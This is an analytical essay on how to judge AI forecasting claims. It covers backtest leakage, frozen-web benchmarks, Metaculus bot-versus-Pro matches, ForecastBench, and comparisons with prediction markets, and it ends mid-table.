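The Center for AI Safety's claim about its bot, FiveThirtyNine, rested on a backtest. Phan and colleagues called the bot superhuman because it roughly matched the Metaculus crowd, which usually beats individual forecasters. They used 177 questions about events after October 2023, GPT-4o's stated cutoff, and limited the bot's news search by date. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of several analyses, gives the Brier scores:

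| Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| FiveThirtyNine | 0.0999 |
| FiveThirtyNine after Platt scaling | 0.0934 |
| Metaculus crowd | 0.0952 |

The bot was therefore ahead only after a statistical correction that wasn't applied to the crowd's forecasts. In *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting*, FutureSearch asks whether the bot would still have won if both sides had been corrected. The sample of 177 questions is also too small to show which was more accurate. If the two sides' forecasts typically differed by 10 percentage points, the 95% interval for the difference in their scores would be about ±0.015, several times the gaps in the table.

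Other critics looked for leakage. One of the bot's test questions was whether Israel would attack Iran before May 1, 2024. A reader commenting on *AI forecasting bots incoming*, the version of the announcement posted on the forum LessWrong, described searching Google for "Israel attack on Iran" with a cutoff of October 1, 2023. The top result was dated August 2022 but contained updates from April 19, 2024.

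In the same LessWrong discussion, Danny Halawi, the 2024 system's lead author, reported rerunning the bot's code on 324 questions that had opened after November 2023. The bot scored 0.195 and the crowd 0.141, which put the bot about as far behind the crowd as it was ahead of someone who always answers 50%. Halawi also found that GPT-4o had information about Mike Johnson becoming Speaker of the US House in late October 2023, which was the subject of a Metaculus question. One commenter wanted someone else to check the rerun before trusting it.

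The replies from the bot's side did not address the rerun or the one-sided correction. A commenter called AdamK, probably the co-author Adam Khoja, said that the code checked hidden tags on each page for the date of its last update. The reader who had raised the problem confirmed this, but the tags on the Iran article also gave the date as 2022, so the article would probably have passed the check. The LessWrong announcement introduces FiveThirtyNine as "an AI forecasting bot", omitting the word "superhuman", which the center's website uses at that point. Both versions define superhuman as about as accurate as the crowd, and both say that the bot does poorly on very recent events.

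FutureSearch had to withdraw one of its objections, that the bot had been compared with an average of five random users instead of the crowd. It also disclosed that a simple bot with superhuman accuracy would make much of FutureSearch's work obsolete. But Halawi's rerun doesn't depend on FutureSearch's judgment, and it is the strongest reason to doubt that the bot matched the crowd.

### How much a small leak can matter

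The AIA Forecaster's backtest was more careful. On 498 ForecastBench questions, Alur and colleagues report a Brier score of 0.1076 for the system and 0.1110 for superforecasters. If the two were equally accurate, a gap at least this large in either direction would arise by chance about 15% of the time. The system still scored better when the researchers stretched the human forecasts by the amount that most improved the superforecasters' score.

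To estimate leakage, they had a language model check 4,411 search results, and it flagged 236. They then checked 502 results by hand. Only 16 of the 81 that the model had flagged leaked, as did 9 of the 421 that it had passed. From these figures they estimate that 1.65% of all search results leaked.

The true leak rate may be closer to 3%. The model had flagged 16% of the hand-checked results but only 5% of the full set, so the hand-checked sample apparently contained too many flagged results, which makes the model look better at catching leaks than it was. If 9 in 421 of *all* the unflagged results leaked, the model missed about 89 leaks, not the 26 that Alur and colleagues estimate, and the overall leak rate is 3.1%.

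Either rate understates the risk to a forecast, because it applies to a single search result and a forecast draws on many. If each result has an independent 1.65% chance of containing a leak, a question researched with 20 results has a 28% chance of at least one.

The effect also depends on which questions leak. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, treat a leak as something that moves a forecast part of the way from its honest value to the actual outcome. (Bradly Stadie also co-led the work on the AIA Forecaster.) If it moves the forecast a fraction *w* of the way, then:

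Brier score with leak = (1 − *w*)² × honest Brier score

A vague hint that moves the forecast halfway to the actual outcome therefore removes 75% of the penalty. If the forecast without the hint was 30% and the event happened, the hint raises the forecast to 65% and lowers the score from 0.49 to 0.12. If the forecast without the hint was 95%, the score was already 0.0025, and no leak could improve it much. Leaks matter most when the outcome was a surprise, which is why Zhang and Stadie consider an average leakage rate the wrong thing to measure.

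The AIA Forecaster's lead over superforecasters averages 0.0034 per question, or about 1.7 points in total over 498 questions. Five surprising outcomes like the one above would produce this lead if a hint moved each forecast halfway. A leakage rate of 1.65% could therefore explain the whole lead. Leakage at that rate is much less likely to explain the system's lead over the general public, who scored 0.1451, because that would take about 50 such questions.

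Alur and colleagues' own checks suggest a smaller effect. Before the final corrections, the system scored 0.1159. Removing everything the checking model flagged gave 0.1161, and replacing the forecast with 50% on every question with five or more flags gave 0.1166. But neither check covers leaks the model missed, and the second leaves the forecast unchanged on a question with a single decisive leak. The backtest is reasonable evidence that the system was close to superforecasters on these questions, but not that it was better.

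Leakage can change the ranking of models as well as their scores, because some models are better than others at finding leaks. On a separate set of prediction-market questions, gpt-oss-120b scored 0.1076, better than every other model and the market price. Alur and colleagues dismissed the result as a "mirage" after finding that 17% of the model's searches had returned leaked information, affecting 57% of the questions.

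### Freezing the web

Testers can keep later pages out more reliably by saving copies of web pages before the questions resolve and letting agents read only those. FutureSearch does this in its Bench to the Future series. The saved copies don't change, so they don't pick up later edits or sidebars.

The ranking of saved pages can still leak information about the outcome. According to El Lahib and colleagues, the first version of BTF, from 2025, ranked them using live Google searches, so a page that later events had made important could appear near the top. Epoch AI, which republishes results from the current version, BTF-3, says its 1,907 questions use an offline collection of pages. That should prevent the leak if the ranking is also done offline.

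*FutureSim* (2026) describes a stricter design. Its archive holds 7.36 million news articles from 141 sources. Agents can read only those published by the simulated date and have no access to the live web. The drawback is that they can't consult anything outside the archive, such as an election board's own tables.

FutureSearch makes and runs BTF-3, and enters its own forecasting agent, which it sells. The results may still be right, and a company that uses a benchmark to improve its product has good reason to keep the benchmark accurate. But FutureSearch can improve its agent against the same questions for months, while a competitor may see them once. Suppose it tries 20 equally accurate versions of its agent, and luck typically moves each version's score by 0.002. The version with the best score will look almost 0.004 better than it is, which is as large as the gap between the agents ranked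 second and fifth.

Epoch AI lists some models twice, once in FutureSearch's agent and once in the model developer's own. Comparing the two results shows how much FutureSearch's agent adds, but repeated tuning would distort this comparison most, so comparisons between models running in the same agent are more reliable. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) describes a benchmark that gives every agent the same questions, cutoff and tools, and blocks prediction-market sites so that agents can't copy market prices.

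### Telling a model to forget

A frozen web doesn't remove what the model learned in training. If telling the model to ignore that knowledge worked, decades of old questions would be usable. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* reports a test of this on nine models. The prompt told the models to use only what was known before January 1, 2023. About 200 of the test's Metaculus questions had resolved before the earliest of the models' training cutoffs, and 276 resolved after the latest.

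The instruction closed only 48% of the gap. If it had worked fully, and the two groups of questions were equally hard, the models would have done equally well on both. It worked best on business questions (91%) and worst on politics and geopolitics (33%), perhaps because models are trained on so much text about elections and wars. Also asking for step-by-step reasoning made little difference.

The older questions might have been easier, so the researchers also compared two models on the same questions from late 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered that period, scored 0.136. GPT-5.1, whose training data ended in September, scored 0.204. On questions that neither could have known about, GPT-5.1 did slightly better. DeepSeek may have remembered background news rather than the outcomes, but that is also leakage if the model is supposed to be forecasting from January 2023.

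Zhang and Stadie show that a drop in a model's scores after its training cutoff isn't reliable evidence of leakage. They scored five leading models only on questions that had resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, and four still did significantly better on the earlier ones. A model's training data is more informative about events near its cutoff, so its forecasts get worse with time even without leakage.

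A better check uses an older model that can't have seen any of the outcomes. If the new model's Brier score worsens by 0.05 between the earlier and later questions, and the older model's worsens by 0.03, leakage accounts for about 0.02. This assumes that, without leakage, both models' scores would have worsened equally. Using methods of this kind, Zhang and Stadie found one sign of leakage near a cutoff. They found no significant leakage near the cutoffs of five models for which the simpler check had suggested it.

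### Judging a backtest

A reader who sees a backtest in a service's advertising can ask:

- Did the questions resolve after the model's release, or only after its stated cutoff? A gap of a few months after the cutoff is a reasonable compromise.
- Did the agents read saved pages, or did they use live search with a date filter? If search was live, how many *questions* were affected by leaks?
- Could every possible answer have been confirmed by the time of the test? If not, the choice of questions gives some answers away.
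- Could the agents see human forecasts? If so, matching the crowd may only show that they copied it.
- Did both sides forecast on the same date and get the same statistical corrections?
- How many versions did the developer try, and did the best one also win on questions from another period?

The last point matters because one event can affect the answers to many questions. Suppose each question in a set has an 80% chance of a yes if one party wins an election and a 20% chance if the other does, and the election is a toss-up. A forecaster that accounts for both outcomes gives each question 50% and scores 0.25. A forecaster that assumes the first party will win gives 80%, and scores about 0.16 if it does and 0.52 if it doesn't. The second forecaster's average score is worse, but half the time it will rank first. Reducing this effect of luck takes questions from another period with a different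 election, not just more questions from the same period.

Evidence on whether backtests predict live results is mixed. Dan Schwarz, FutureSearch's chief executive, says in The Transcript Desk's *AI Superforecasters Are Here* that Bench to the Future showed AI forecasters improving some months before live contests showed it. If he is right, the backtest was useful for tracking progress, but Schwarz has a stake in the claim and made it after the live results were known.

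The AIA Forecaster did no worse live than in its backtest. On past questions it scored 0.126, behind market prices at 0.111 (lower is better). On 64 live markets it scored 0.100, slightly ahead of market prices at 0.111. That is too few markets to show that it really improved, but the results give no sign that leakage had improved its backtest score.

Live results gave less support to the 2024 claim. In the quarter when the Center for AI Safety announced that its bot, FiveThirtyNine, matched the crowd, a team of the best bots in Metaculus's live tournament scored 11.3 points per question below the Pro Forecasters, with a 95% interval from −21.8 to −0.7. This isn't a direct test of FiveThirtyNine, because the bots, questions and human opponents were all different. A direct test would run the same agents, unchanged, on past questions and then on live ones, and compare the two rankings.

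## The record against skilled human forecasters

Live contests avoid leakage. The best-controlled one is a series of matches that Metaculus has run since 2024 between top bots and ten of its Pro Forecasters (Pros). The Metaculus Cup and ForecastBench add to the evidence, but their results are harder to interpret.

### Ten Pros against ten bots

Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* describes the match that ran from January to April 2026. The bots got 327 questions, one every two hours, and had 90 minutes to answer each. Metaculus also gave a random 100 of these questions to the Pros, who had three days for each. The Pros could read and discuss one another's forecasts, but the bots saw none of this and so couldn't copy it. On the shared questions, the bots' 90 minutes came at the end of the Pros' three days, so both sides could use nearly the same news.

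Metaculus picked the bot team by ranking all the bots on the questions the Pros weren't given and taking the top ten. Ranking them on the shared questions would have favoured bots that were lucky on those questions. On yes/no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts.

These are the bot team's average head-to-head scores in all six rounds. Zero means equal accuracy, and a negative score means that the Pros did better:

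| Round | Bot team's score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 |

The samples are small. In early 2025, the Pros answered 100 of the bots' 424 questions, according to Wilson and Bash. Metaculus scored 93 shared questions in the next round and 99 in spring 2026.

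A score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower than the Pros did, such as 49% instead of 60%. Metaculus calculated at the time that if the teams had been equally good, the Pros would have had about a 1 in 100,000 chance of such a large lead. A score of −1.25 would mean that the bots typically gave 59.3% where the Pros gave 60%.

The bots improved by 18.8 points between these two rounds, with a 95% interval of roughly 9.5 to 28, which is too large a gain to be luck. Metaculus didn't match bots against Pros in fall 2025, so the results don't show exactly when the bots caught up. The two teams' forecasts also became more alike. The spread of scores on single questions, calculated from the intervals, fell from about 42 points to 18.

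### Why a close result doesn't prove equality

Metaculus warns readers not to mistake the spring result for a tie, because a difference that isn't statistically significant can still be moderate in size. The spring data are consistent with bots typically giving anywhere from 57% to 61% where the Pros gave 60%.

Showing that two teams are equal takes a different test. The tester first chooses a range of gaps too small to matter, then checks whether the whole interval lies inside it. If a gap of up to 5 points doesn't matter, the spring result narrowly passes.

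The summer result doesn't pass, even though its average is closer to zero. Wilson reports a p-value of 0.935, which means that two equally good teams would differ by at least 0.26 points 93.5% of the time, not that there is a 93.5% chance the teams are equal. The p-value implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, so the 95% interval runs from about −6.5 to 6. The spring interval was a little over half as wide.

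Averaging the two rounds, with more weight on the more precise one, gives about −1.0, with an interval from −4.1 to 2.1. In the 2026 matches, a team of top bots was probably about as accurate as a team of Pros. The Pros have won all six rounds, but the first four are weak evidence about current bots, and if the teams were equally good, the Pros would still win both of the last two rounds a quarter of the time.

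In spring, the Pros outscored the bots on 64% of the questions, which would be unlikely if each question were a coin toss. This seems to favour the Pros more strongly, but an overconfident forecaster can win most questions and still have a worse average score. Suppose several events each have a 90% chance, and one forecaster says 90% while another says 95%. The second forecaster wins on 90% of the questions but loses by about 2 points on average, because each rare miss lowers its score so much. In spring, many of the bots' wins were by larger margins than the Pros' wins.

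The bot team trailed the Pros on yes/no questions (−2.5) and multiple-choice questions (−5.0), and led on numerical ones (+3.5). A year earlier it had trailed badly on all three. Metaculus cautions against drawing strong conclusions from these differences, since only nine of the questions were multiple choice. The site also rejects the worst numerical forecasts, so a bot that submits one isn't penalised.

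### How single bots compare

Someone who pays for a forecasting service usually gets one system's forecast rather than the median of ten. Metaculus also ranked the Pros and bots individually, and the Pros did better in that comparison. They took nine of the top ten places in spring. Wilson reports that they took the top four places and six of the top ten in summer.

On the spring questions that both the Pros and the bots answered, the ten Pros' average peer scores ranged from 18.6 to 25.3. Of Preseen's two bots, the one with the higher total score averaged 19.3. Cassi's bot averaged 17.4 and Mantic's averaged 12.9. These figures are too imprecise to rank the companies. Mantic's 95% interval, for example, ran from 4.7 to 21.1.

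This comparison favors the Pros in one respect, because each of them could read nine colleagues' forecasts and comments before answering, while each bot worked alone. That probably also explains how the bot team could nearly match the Pro team even though most Pros beat every bot. The Pros had already shared much of what they knew, so taking their median added little, while the bots' separate errors could cancel out. In spring, the top bot alone scored −4.5 against the Pros, and teams of two to ten bots scored about −2.

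The near-parity also applies only to the best bots, and an average entrant is still far behind a Pro. A team of all 274 bots in the summer tournament scored −12.1, much worse than the top ten.

Metaculus ranks individual forecasters by their total score, so that a bot can't win by being lucky on a handful of questions. But a bot that misses questions loses points however accurate it is. Preseen's other bot answered only 71 of the 99 shared questions in spring and finished 15th. Its average score of 23.2 would have put it fifth, ahead of six of the Pros, though the interval around that average ran from 11 to 35. In the full bot tournament, FutureSearch's bot came 41st because it answered only 51 questions. Its average would have placed it in the top five.

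### The Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup attracts more publicity than the Pro matches but is a weaker test, because Metaculus reveals the community prediction on its public questions after a while. People and bots can then both learn from the crowd, which they can't do in the sealed Pro matches. According to Metaculus, the Cup runs once a season, with new topical questions each week and $5,000 in prizes. Each season has about fifty questions.

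Specialised bots have done well in the Cup since 2025, as have bots that Metaculus runs with its standard prompt. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives the ranks of Metaculus's own bots, both among all entrants and among those who answered more than three quarters of the questions:

| Season | Specialised bot | Metaculus's bot, all entrants | Metaculus's bot, regular entrants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | Mantic, 8th | 37th of 551 | 37th of 51 |
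| Fall 2025 | Mantic, 4th | 23rd of 539 | 23rd of 42 |
| Spring 2026 | Preseen, 3rd | 33rd of 1,130 | 33rd of 54 |

Metaculus's spring bot ranked in the top 3% of all entrants but in the bottom half of regular entrants. The two rankings differ because the Cup rewards answering more questions as well as forecasting accurately. Someone who averages 10 points on all fifty questions finishes with 500, while a better forecaster who averages 25 points on only fifteen questions finishes with 375. Most people answer only some of the questions, but a bot can answer all of them. A rank among regular entrants is therefore a better guide to accuracy than a percentile of the whole field.

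An AI won the Cup for the first time in summer 2026, Hindustan Times reported that September in *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). On August 20, while the contest was still running, bots held five of the top ten places. According to the leaderboard de Neufville published, a bot called laertes led with 661 points, 40 ahead of the best human and 128 ahead of Mantic's bot, which was fifth.

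Those gaps are small compared with the effect of luck. If the scores of two equally good entrants differed as much per question as the two teams' scores did in the spring match, luck would typically separate them by 18 × √50, or about 128 points, over fifty questions. That is the gap between first and fifth place in August. Single entrants' scores probably vary more than those of teams of ten, so the effect of luck is likely to be larger than this estimate. Having several hundred entrants also makes it more likely that one of them wins by luck.

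But luck is a poor explanation for a small number of bots reaching the top eight four seasons in a row, against hundreds of people. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, calls these "exhibition results" and doesn't think they prove that bots equal human forecasters. He does now consider the bots close to top human performance, though a year earlier he had written that the best language models couldn't compete on social and political questions.

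### ForecastBench

ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters. Half of the 500 questions in each round are market questions, taken from the prediction markets Polymarket and Manifold and from the forecasting sites of Metaculus and the RAND Corporation. The other half are dataset questions, which a program generates by filling in templates with data on armed conflicts, the economy, share prices and Wikipedia pages. Forecasters see a market question's price from ten days before their forecasts are due, according to *The copier line*, so part of their accuracy on those questions may come from that price.

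In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI systems had likely reached parity with superforecasters. On market questions, Cassi's system and an anonymous entry ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast, the first time a named system had done so. The institute considers this significant because market questions often concern one-off events that call for judgment. AI systems had already matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May. By July, 17 entries were ahead of them on a preliminary leaderboard that counts only those questions, and the top three were from a company called Torchcast.

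This changed quickly. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, which followed a survey published in February 2026, still reported that the best AI's error on market questions was almost 50% larger than the superforecasters'. In that survey, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the benchmark by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033.

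The July announcement was of parity with superforecasters. Lightning Rod's *AI reaches human superforecaster range* shows that the superforecasters' median still ranked first overall on July 6 with 69.3 points, while Lightning Rod's own model ranked fourth with 67.7. The institute tested whether such gaps could be due to chance. The one-sided p-value was 0.41 for Cassi, which is almost no sign of a difference, and between 0.14 and 0.16 for the entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. All these entries count as "statistically indistinguishable" from superforecasters, but the lower p-values are weak evidence that the superforecasters were still ahead.

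### The dispute over the 2024 forecasts

The superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024, while the AI systems they are compared with answered different questions up to two years later, so ForecastBench has to estimate how the superforecasters would have done on the newer questions.

Superforecasters' scores on older questions can be compared with AI systems' scores on newer ones by adjusting for difficulty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.12 on the 2024 questions. A simple program that answered questions in both years scored 0.20 in 2024 and 0.17 in 2026, so the newer questions were apparently easier by 0.03. The superforecasters' adjusted score, which a new system has to match, is then 0.09. This method assumes that the questions became easier for people by the same amount as for the program. If the newer questions were easier only for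 programs, because they relied more on data, the adjusted score would be too demanding a target for AI. If they were easier only for people, it would be too lenient.

The institute acknowledges that this extrapolation becomes less reliable with time, that many of the intervals overlap, and that rankings may change as more questions resolve.

Good Judgment thinks these caveats undermine the announcement. Its *Not So Fast* objects that the 2024 forecasts came from individuals who worked largely alone and barely updated their answers. The company's superforecasters normally discuss questions and revise their forecasts as news arrives, and randomised trials in Tetlock's research found that teams did better than individuals. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and would lose business if clients believed an AI service was just as good, but its objection is fair. Although the benchmark's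 median removes some individual errors by combining many people's forecasts, it can't reproduce what they would have learned from one another.

Good Judgment also disputes the choice of questions. The institute's examples of market questions included whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Good Judgment argues that both depend on databases, where AI is strong, and don't resemble the novel geopolitical problems its clients bring. This makes the institute's distinction between questions of data and questions of judgment less clear than the labels suggest.

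Some superforecasters in the February survey also argued that, with so many AI systems entering ForecastBench, one would eventually beat the human score by luck. Luck could explain a single entry just above the superforecasters. It is a weaker explanation for 17 entries, although these aren't independent results, because they answered similar questions and several came from the same developers.

Good Judgment has only thin evidence that its forecasters are better than AI. It says language models haven't equalled superforecasters in its client work, but admits the sample is small. It also cites a *Financial Times* test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system did no better than the market. Before the September 2025 cut, the superforecasters' probability of a cut was 100%, the market's was in the low 90s, and the AI's was at times below 90%. But a forecast of 100% always looks best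 when the event happens, so one meeting can't show better judgment.

Finally, the company cited Metaculus' *FutureEval* page, which at the time described the Pros as leading every season "by a large margin". The two matches in 2026 have made that description out of date. They also address part of Good Judgment's complaint, because the Pros in those matches were forecasting current questions and could discuss them. Two contests with different weaknesses therefore point to roughly the same result. Neither supports the word "beat" in Alexander's (2026) claim, made in November in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, that AI forecasters now "equal or beat" top humans.

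The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026, along with updated dataset questions and questions that ask for a range. New human forecasts would remove most of the extrapolation, but the results must wait until the questions resolve. Good Judgment predicts that a round with the same design would help only until its human forecasts became outdated too. It prefers a continuing public contest in which people and AI systems update their forecasts on questions that decision-makers choose.

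### Will AI pull ahead?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, predicted in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams using simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They argue that much of the error in such forecasts comes from chance in the events themselves, and that trained people are already close to the limit of what anyone can predict. Chess has no such limit, so computers could become far better than human players.

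Parity doesn't contradict this prediction, and no contest has yet shown AI clearly ahead of a skilled human team. But the contests don't test the prediction directly. Only some of the 99 shared questions in a Metaculus season concern geopolitics, while others cover topics such as petrol prices and global temperatures. An AI system could lead overall because of its numerical forecasts and still be behind on wars and elections.

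The bots' scores over time don't show whether the bots and the human forecasters have both reached a ceiling. The scores improved by almost 19 points in less than a year, then by only 1 point between spring and summer 2026. A ceiling would explain the slowdown, but the 1-point gain has a standard error of about 3.6 points. Metaculus estimates that general models improve by 0.9 points a month, which would be about 3.6 points over four months. The measured gain is compatible with that rate and with no progress at all.

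A fair test would use only geopolitical questions and a current team of trained people who can talk to one another and use simple tools. The organizers would also have to define "meaningfully" beforehand, and a lead of 5 head-to-head points would be reasonable. Detecting a lead of that size would take about 100 independent questions if scores vary as little as they did in spring 2026, but nearly 300 if the spread is 30 points per question. An AI lead of at least 5 points in each of two separate periods, both clearly larger than luck could explain, would refute the prediction. The test needs two periods because a single election or war can decide many questions at once.

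Confirming the prediction would take longer, since it concerns what AI will never do. The best evidence would be several years in which models kept improving at other tasks while their geopolitical forecasts stayed level with those of human teams. Even that would be ambiguous if the people came to rely on the same models. De Neufville says that top forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their analysis, so a human team's forecasts may increasingly be AI forecasts that people have corrected. The test would then have to compare the AI forecasts before and after people changed them.

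## The record against prediction markets

The best AI forecasters have roughly matched small teams of skilled people. A busy prediction market is harder to beat, because anyone who thinks its price is wrong can profit by correcting it, including skilled forecasters and people who run their own AI forecasters.

### Why prices are hard to beat

Prices respond quickly to news in a liquid market, where people can trade substantial amounts without moving the price much. On June 27, 2025, Elon Musk announced that his company xAI would release its Grok 4 model just after July 4. Alur and colleagues show that the price of a contract on whether the model would come out in 2025 then jumped to between 95 and 99 cents. A forecast made that morning would have been out of date by the evening.

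Prediction markets update more often than surveys of experts. Kalshi's prices on Federal Reserve decisions move by the minute, while the New York Fed's survey of large bond dealers comes out every six weeks (Fortune, 2026). But Fortune also reports that much of Kalshi's advantage in accuracy over other forecasters comes from a single Fed meeting, in September 2024.

Even busy markets can be wrong. Before the Fed's July 2026 meeting, futures prices implied a two-thirds chance that rates would stay the same, while Kalshi's price was up to ten points higher, according to *Kalshi banks on its predictions' accuracy* (Hoffman, 2026). The Fed left rates unchanged. At least one of these probabilities was wrong, but one meeting can't show which market was better.

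A service that is given the market price should be judged by how much its Brier score improves on the price's own score. If it just repeats a price of 90%, it will usually score well but tell the user nothing new. On ForecastBench's market questions, Alur and colleagues found that the price alone scored 0.096. Their model did worse (0.103) when it had the price but couldn't search, and better (0.075) when it had both the price and search.

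### The AIA Forecaster on liquid markets

For a harder test, Alur and colleagues took 322 contracts from a public prediction market, all of which resolved between April 2 and May 23, 2025. The contracts covered politics, economics and technology. Each had been open for at least a week, with at least 5,000 contracts traded. That is a low bar for a "liquid" market, since a contract pays at most $1 and so as little as a few thousand dollars may have changed hands. The AIA Forecaster made a forecast at five dates in the life of each contract, for a total of 1,610. The researchers then looked for the mix of forecast and price that would have scored best:

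| Forecast | Brier score | Weight in the blend |
|---|---|---|
| AIA Forecaster | 0.126 | 33% (95% interval 12% to 47%) |
| Market price | 0.111 | 67% (53% to 80%) |
| Blend of the two | 0.106 | |

The market was more accurate than the service, and the blend was more accurate than either. If the market and the service were equally accurate, a gap this large between them would still arise by chance about 6% of the time.

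It may seem odd that mixing in a worse forecaster makes a good one better. Here is an example with invented numbers, in which both events happen:

| | Market | Service | Blend (two thirds market) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event A | 90% | 45% | 75% |
| Event B | 60% | 90% | 70% |
| Brier score | 0.085 | 0.156 | 0.076 |

The service's score is almost twice as bad as the market's, but the service does well on event B, where the market does badly. Because the Brier score penalises large errors so heavily, reducing the market's error on B improves the score more than the added error on A worsens it.

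In general, if the service has a Brier score of *S* and a weight of *w*, the market has a score of *M*, and *D* is the average squared gap between their forecasts, then:

blend score = *wS* + (1 − *w*)*M* − *w*(1 − *w*)*D*

A forecaster that is less accurate than the market still deserves some weight if it disagrees with the market enough, that is, if *S* − *M* is less than *D*. For the AIA Forecaster, *S* − *M* was 0.015, and the published scores imply that *D* was about 0.044, which corresponds to a typical disagreement of 21 percentage points. The exact weight matters little, because by the same formula any weight up to about 65% would have beaten the market's forecasts alone. A simple average of the two would have scored 0.107.

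The evidence for the blend is weaker than 1,610 independent forecasts would provide, because the five forecasts for each contract share one outcome. The effective sample is closer to 322, and the intervals are too narrow if the researchers treated every forecast as independent. Leakage is a bigger worry, because in a backtest the service may be able to find the actual outcome. If the market gave that outcome a 20% chance and the service had found it, blending would cut the squared error from 0.64 to 0.28. About 20 such cases, a little over 1% of the forecasts, would produce the whole gain if blending made no difference to the rest.

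The live test avoids this problem, but its 64 resolved markets are too few to confirm the result. The blend is a reasonable idea, and one test of it has been encouraging.

### What ForecastBench's market scores measure

*The copier line*, an August 2026 analysis of ForecastBench, compares 527 entries with the shown price, the ten-day-old market price that ForecastBench calls the freeze value. Each entry had at least 50 resolved market questions. Of these entries, 442 scored significantly worse than the market price, and none demonstrably beat it after a correction for running 527 tests.

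Two entries came close. Cassi's had a Brier score 0.022 better than the market's, and the superforecasters' median was 0.017 better. Tested alone, each result would be statistically significant (p = 0.004 and p = 0.017). Many of the other entries were clearly worse than the market, but 90 might have been equal to it. If all 90 were equal, about two would still score this far ahead by luck alone.

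*The copier line* argues that these two p-values still deserve attention because other people had singled out both forecasters weeks earlier. This is a good argument for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's human standard from the start, but a weaker one for Cassi. The Forecasting Research Institute drew attention to Cassi because it ranked so high on market questions, so its lead had already influenced the choice.

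The analysis also describes its test as a comparison with the price shown to forecasters, but its scores are measured against the price on the day the forecasts were due. No forecaster had that price, and it was more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.077 compared with 0.084 for the shown price. Some of the 442 entries may therefore have been as accurate as the shown price. Cassi's lead over the shown price would be about 0.030, but even that would probably not be statistically significant after the correction, which requires the best of 527 entries to have a p-value of about 1 in 10,000.

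### Reading the index

ForecastBench publishes its results on an index where higher is better. It starts with the forecaster's Brier score minus the market's on the same questions, then adds the market's average Brier score across all the benchmark's market questions. The result is the score in this formula:

index = (1 − √score) × 100

For the superforecasters, the score in August was −0.0173 + 0.0769, or 0.0596, which gives an index of 75.6. The same calculation shows what a forecaster would get for copying a price:

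| Forecaster | Index on market questions, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Always 50% | about 50 |
| ForecastBench's own models, without the price | 51.5 |
| ForecastBench's own models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copy of the shown price | 70.9 |
| Copy of the price on the due date | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 |
| Cassi | 76.6 |

When they weren't shown the market price, ForecastBench's own models did little better than someone who always answers 50%. Showing them the price raised their score by more than 16 points, but they would have scored higher still by copying it unchanged. Of the 273 entries on the public leaderboard, 204 scored no higher than copying the shown price would have. An index of 68 on market questions is also lower than a user would get by copying the price for free.

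These results don't show that the other entries merely copied market prices. Some anonymous entries were within half a point of a market price on more than half of their questions, and Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it saw. But about half of the market questions had prices within five points of 0% or 100%, where any sensible forecaster would be close to the market. The superforecasters could see the price too, and one wrote that 36% seemed "about right".

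A forecaster's index can also change over time when its forecasts don't. The superforecasters' 2024 forecasts are fixed, and their lead over the market has stayed at about 0.017, yet their index fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August. The drop came from newly resolved questions, which raised the market's average Brier score, a part of every forecaster's index, from about 0.056 to 0.077. Comparing an AI system's August index with the superforecasters' April index would therefore wrongly suggest that the system was far behind. Index values are comparable only if they are from the same day, and the difference from the market's Brier score is a safer figure to quote.

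### Federal Reserve decisions

Interest-rate decisions are a demanding test because many professionals trade on them. In the *Financial Times* test of July 2026, an AI system only matched the market on Fed decisions since November 2024. According to Good Judgment, this was a backtest with controls on the information available to the system.

The system's rationales suggest that it did no better because it relied on market prices. Before the September 2025 meeting, it started from Polymarket's price and a futures-based tracker. According to its rationale for the April 2026 meeting, it "relied heavily on market-based trackers". A forecaster that starts from the market and changes little will match the market whether or not it can forecast well on its own. The newspaper concluded that the system couldn't yet identify where the market was wrong.

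The Fed holds eight scheduled meetings a year, so the test covered at most about fourteen decisions. That is too few to rule out a modest advantage for either side.

Superforecasters have apparently done better than the futures market. Good Judgment's *Alternative data* cites an earlier *Financial Times* analysis in which they were on average 30% more accurate in 2024 and 2025. Good Judgment also says that when Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, futures traders swung toward expecting the Fed to stop raising rates, while superforecasters barely changed their forecasts and proved right. These examples cover few decisions, and the company chose favourable ones. But they suggest that traders can overreact to dramatic news, and an AI system that follows market prices would repeat their error.

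### Trading records

If a service's forecasts are better than market prices, someone should be able to make money by trading on them. *From Forecasts to a Portfolio* describes how FutureSearch set out to show this in February 2026 by turning its forecasts of 153 Kalshi markets into a simulated portfolio of $100,000. It selected contracts whose price differed from its forecast by at least two percentage points and whose expected annual return was high enough. That left 24 bets, with a target of $4,167 each. The simulation could buy only what real traders were offering at acceptable prices, so it spent about half the money.

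FutureSearch has since added other portfolios, including one with real money. The Preseen founder's account, which Astral Codex Ten reported in July 2026, describes a much larger profit:

| Trader and market | Money | Period | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureSearch, Kalshi | Simulated | February 26 to August 11, 2026 | +49.8% |
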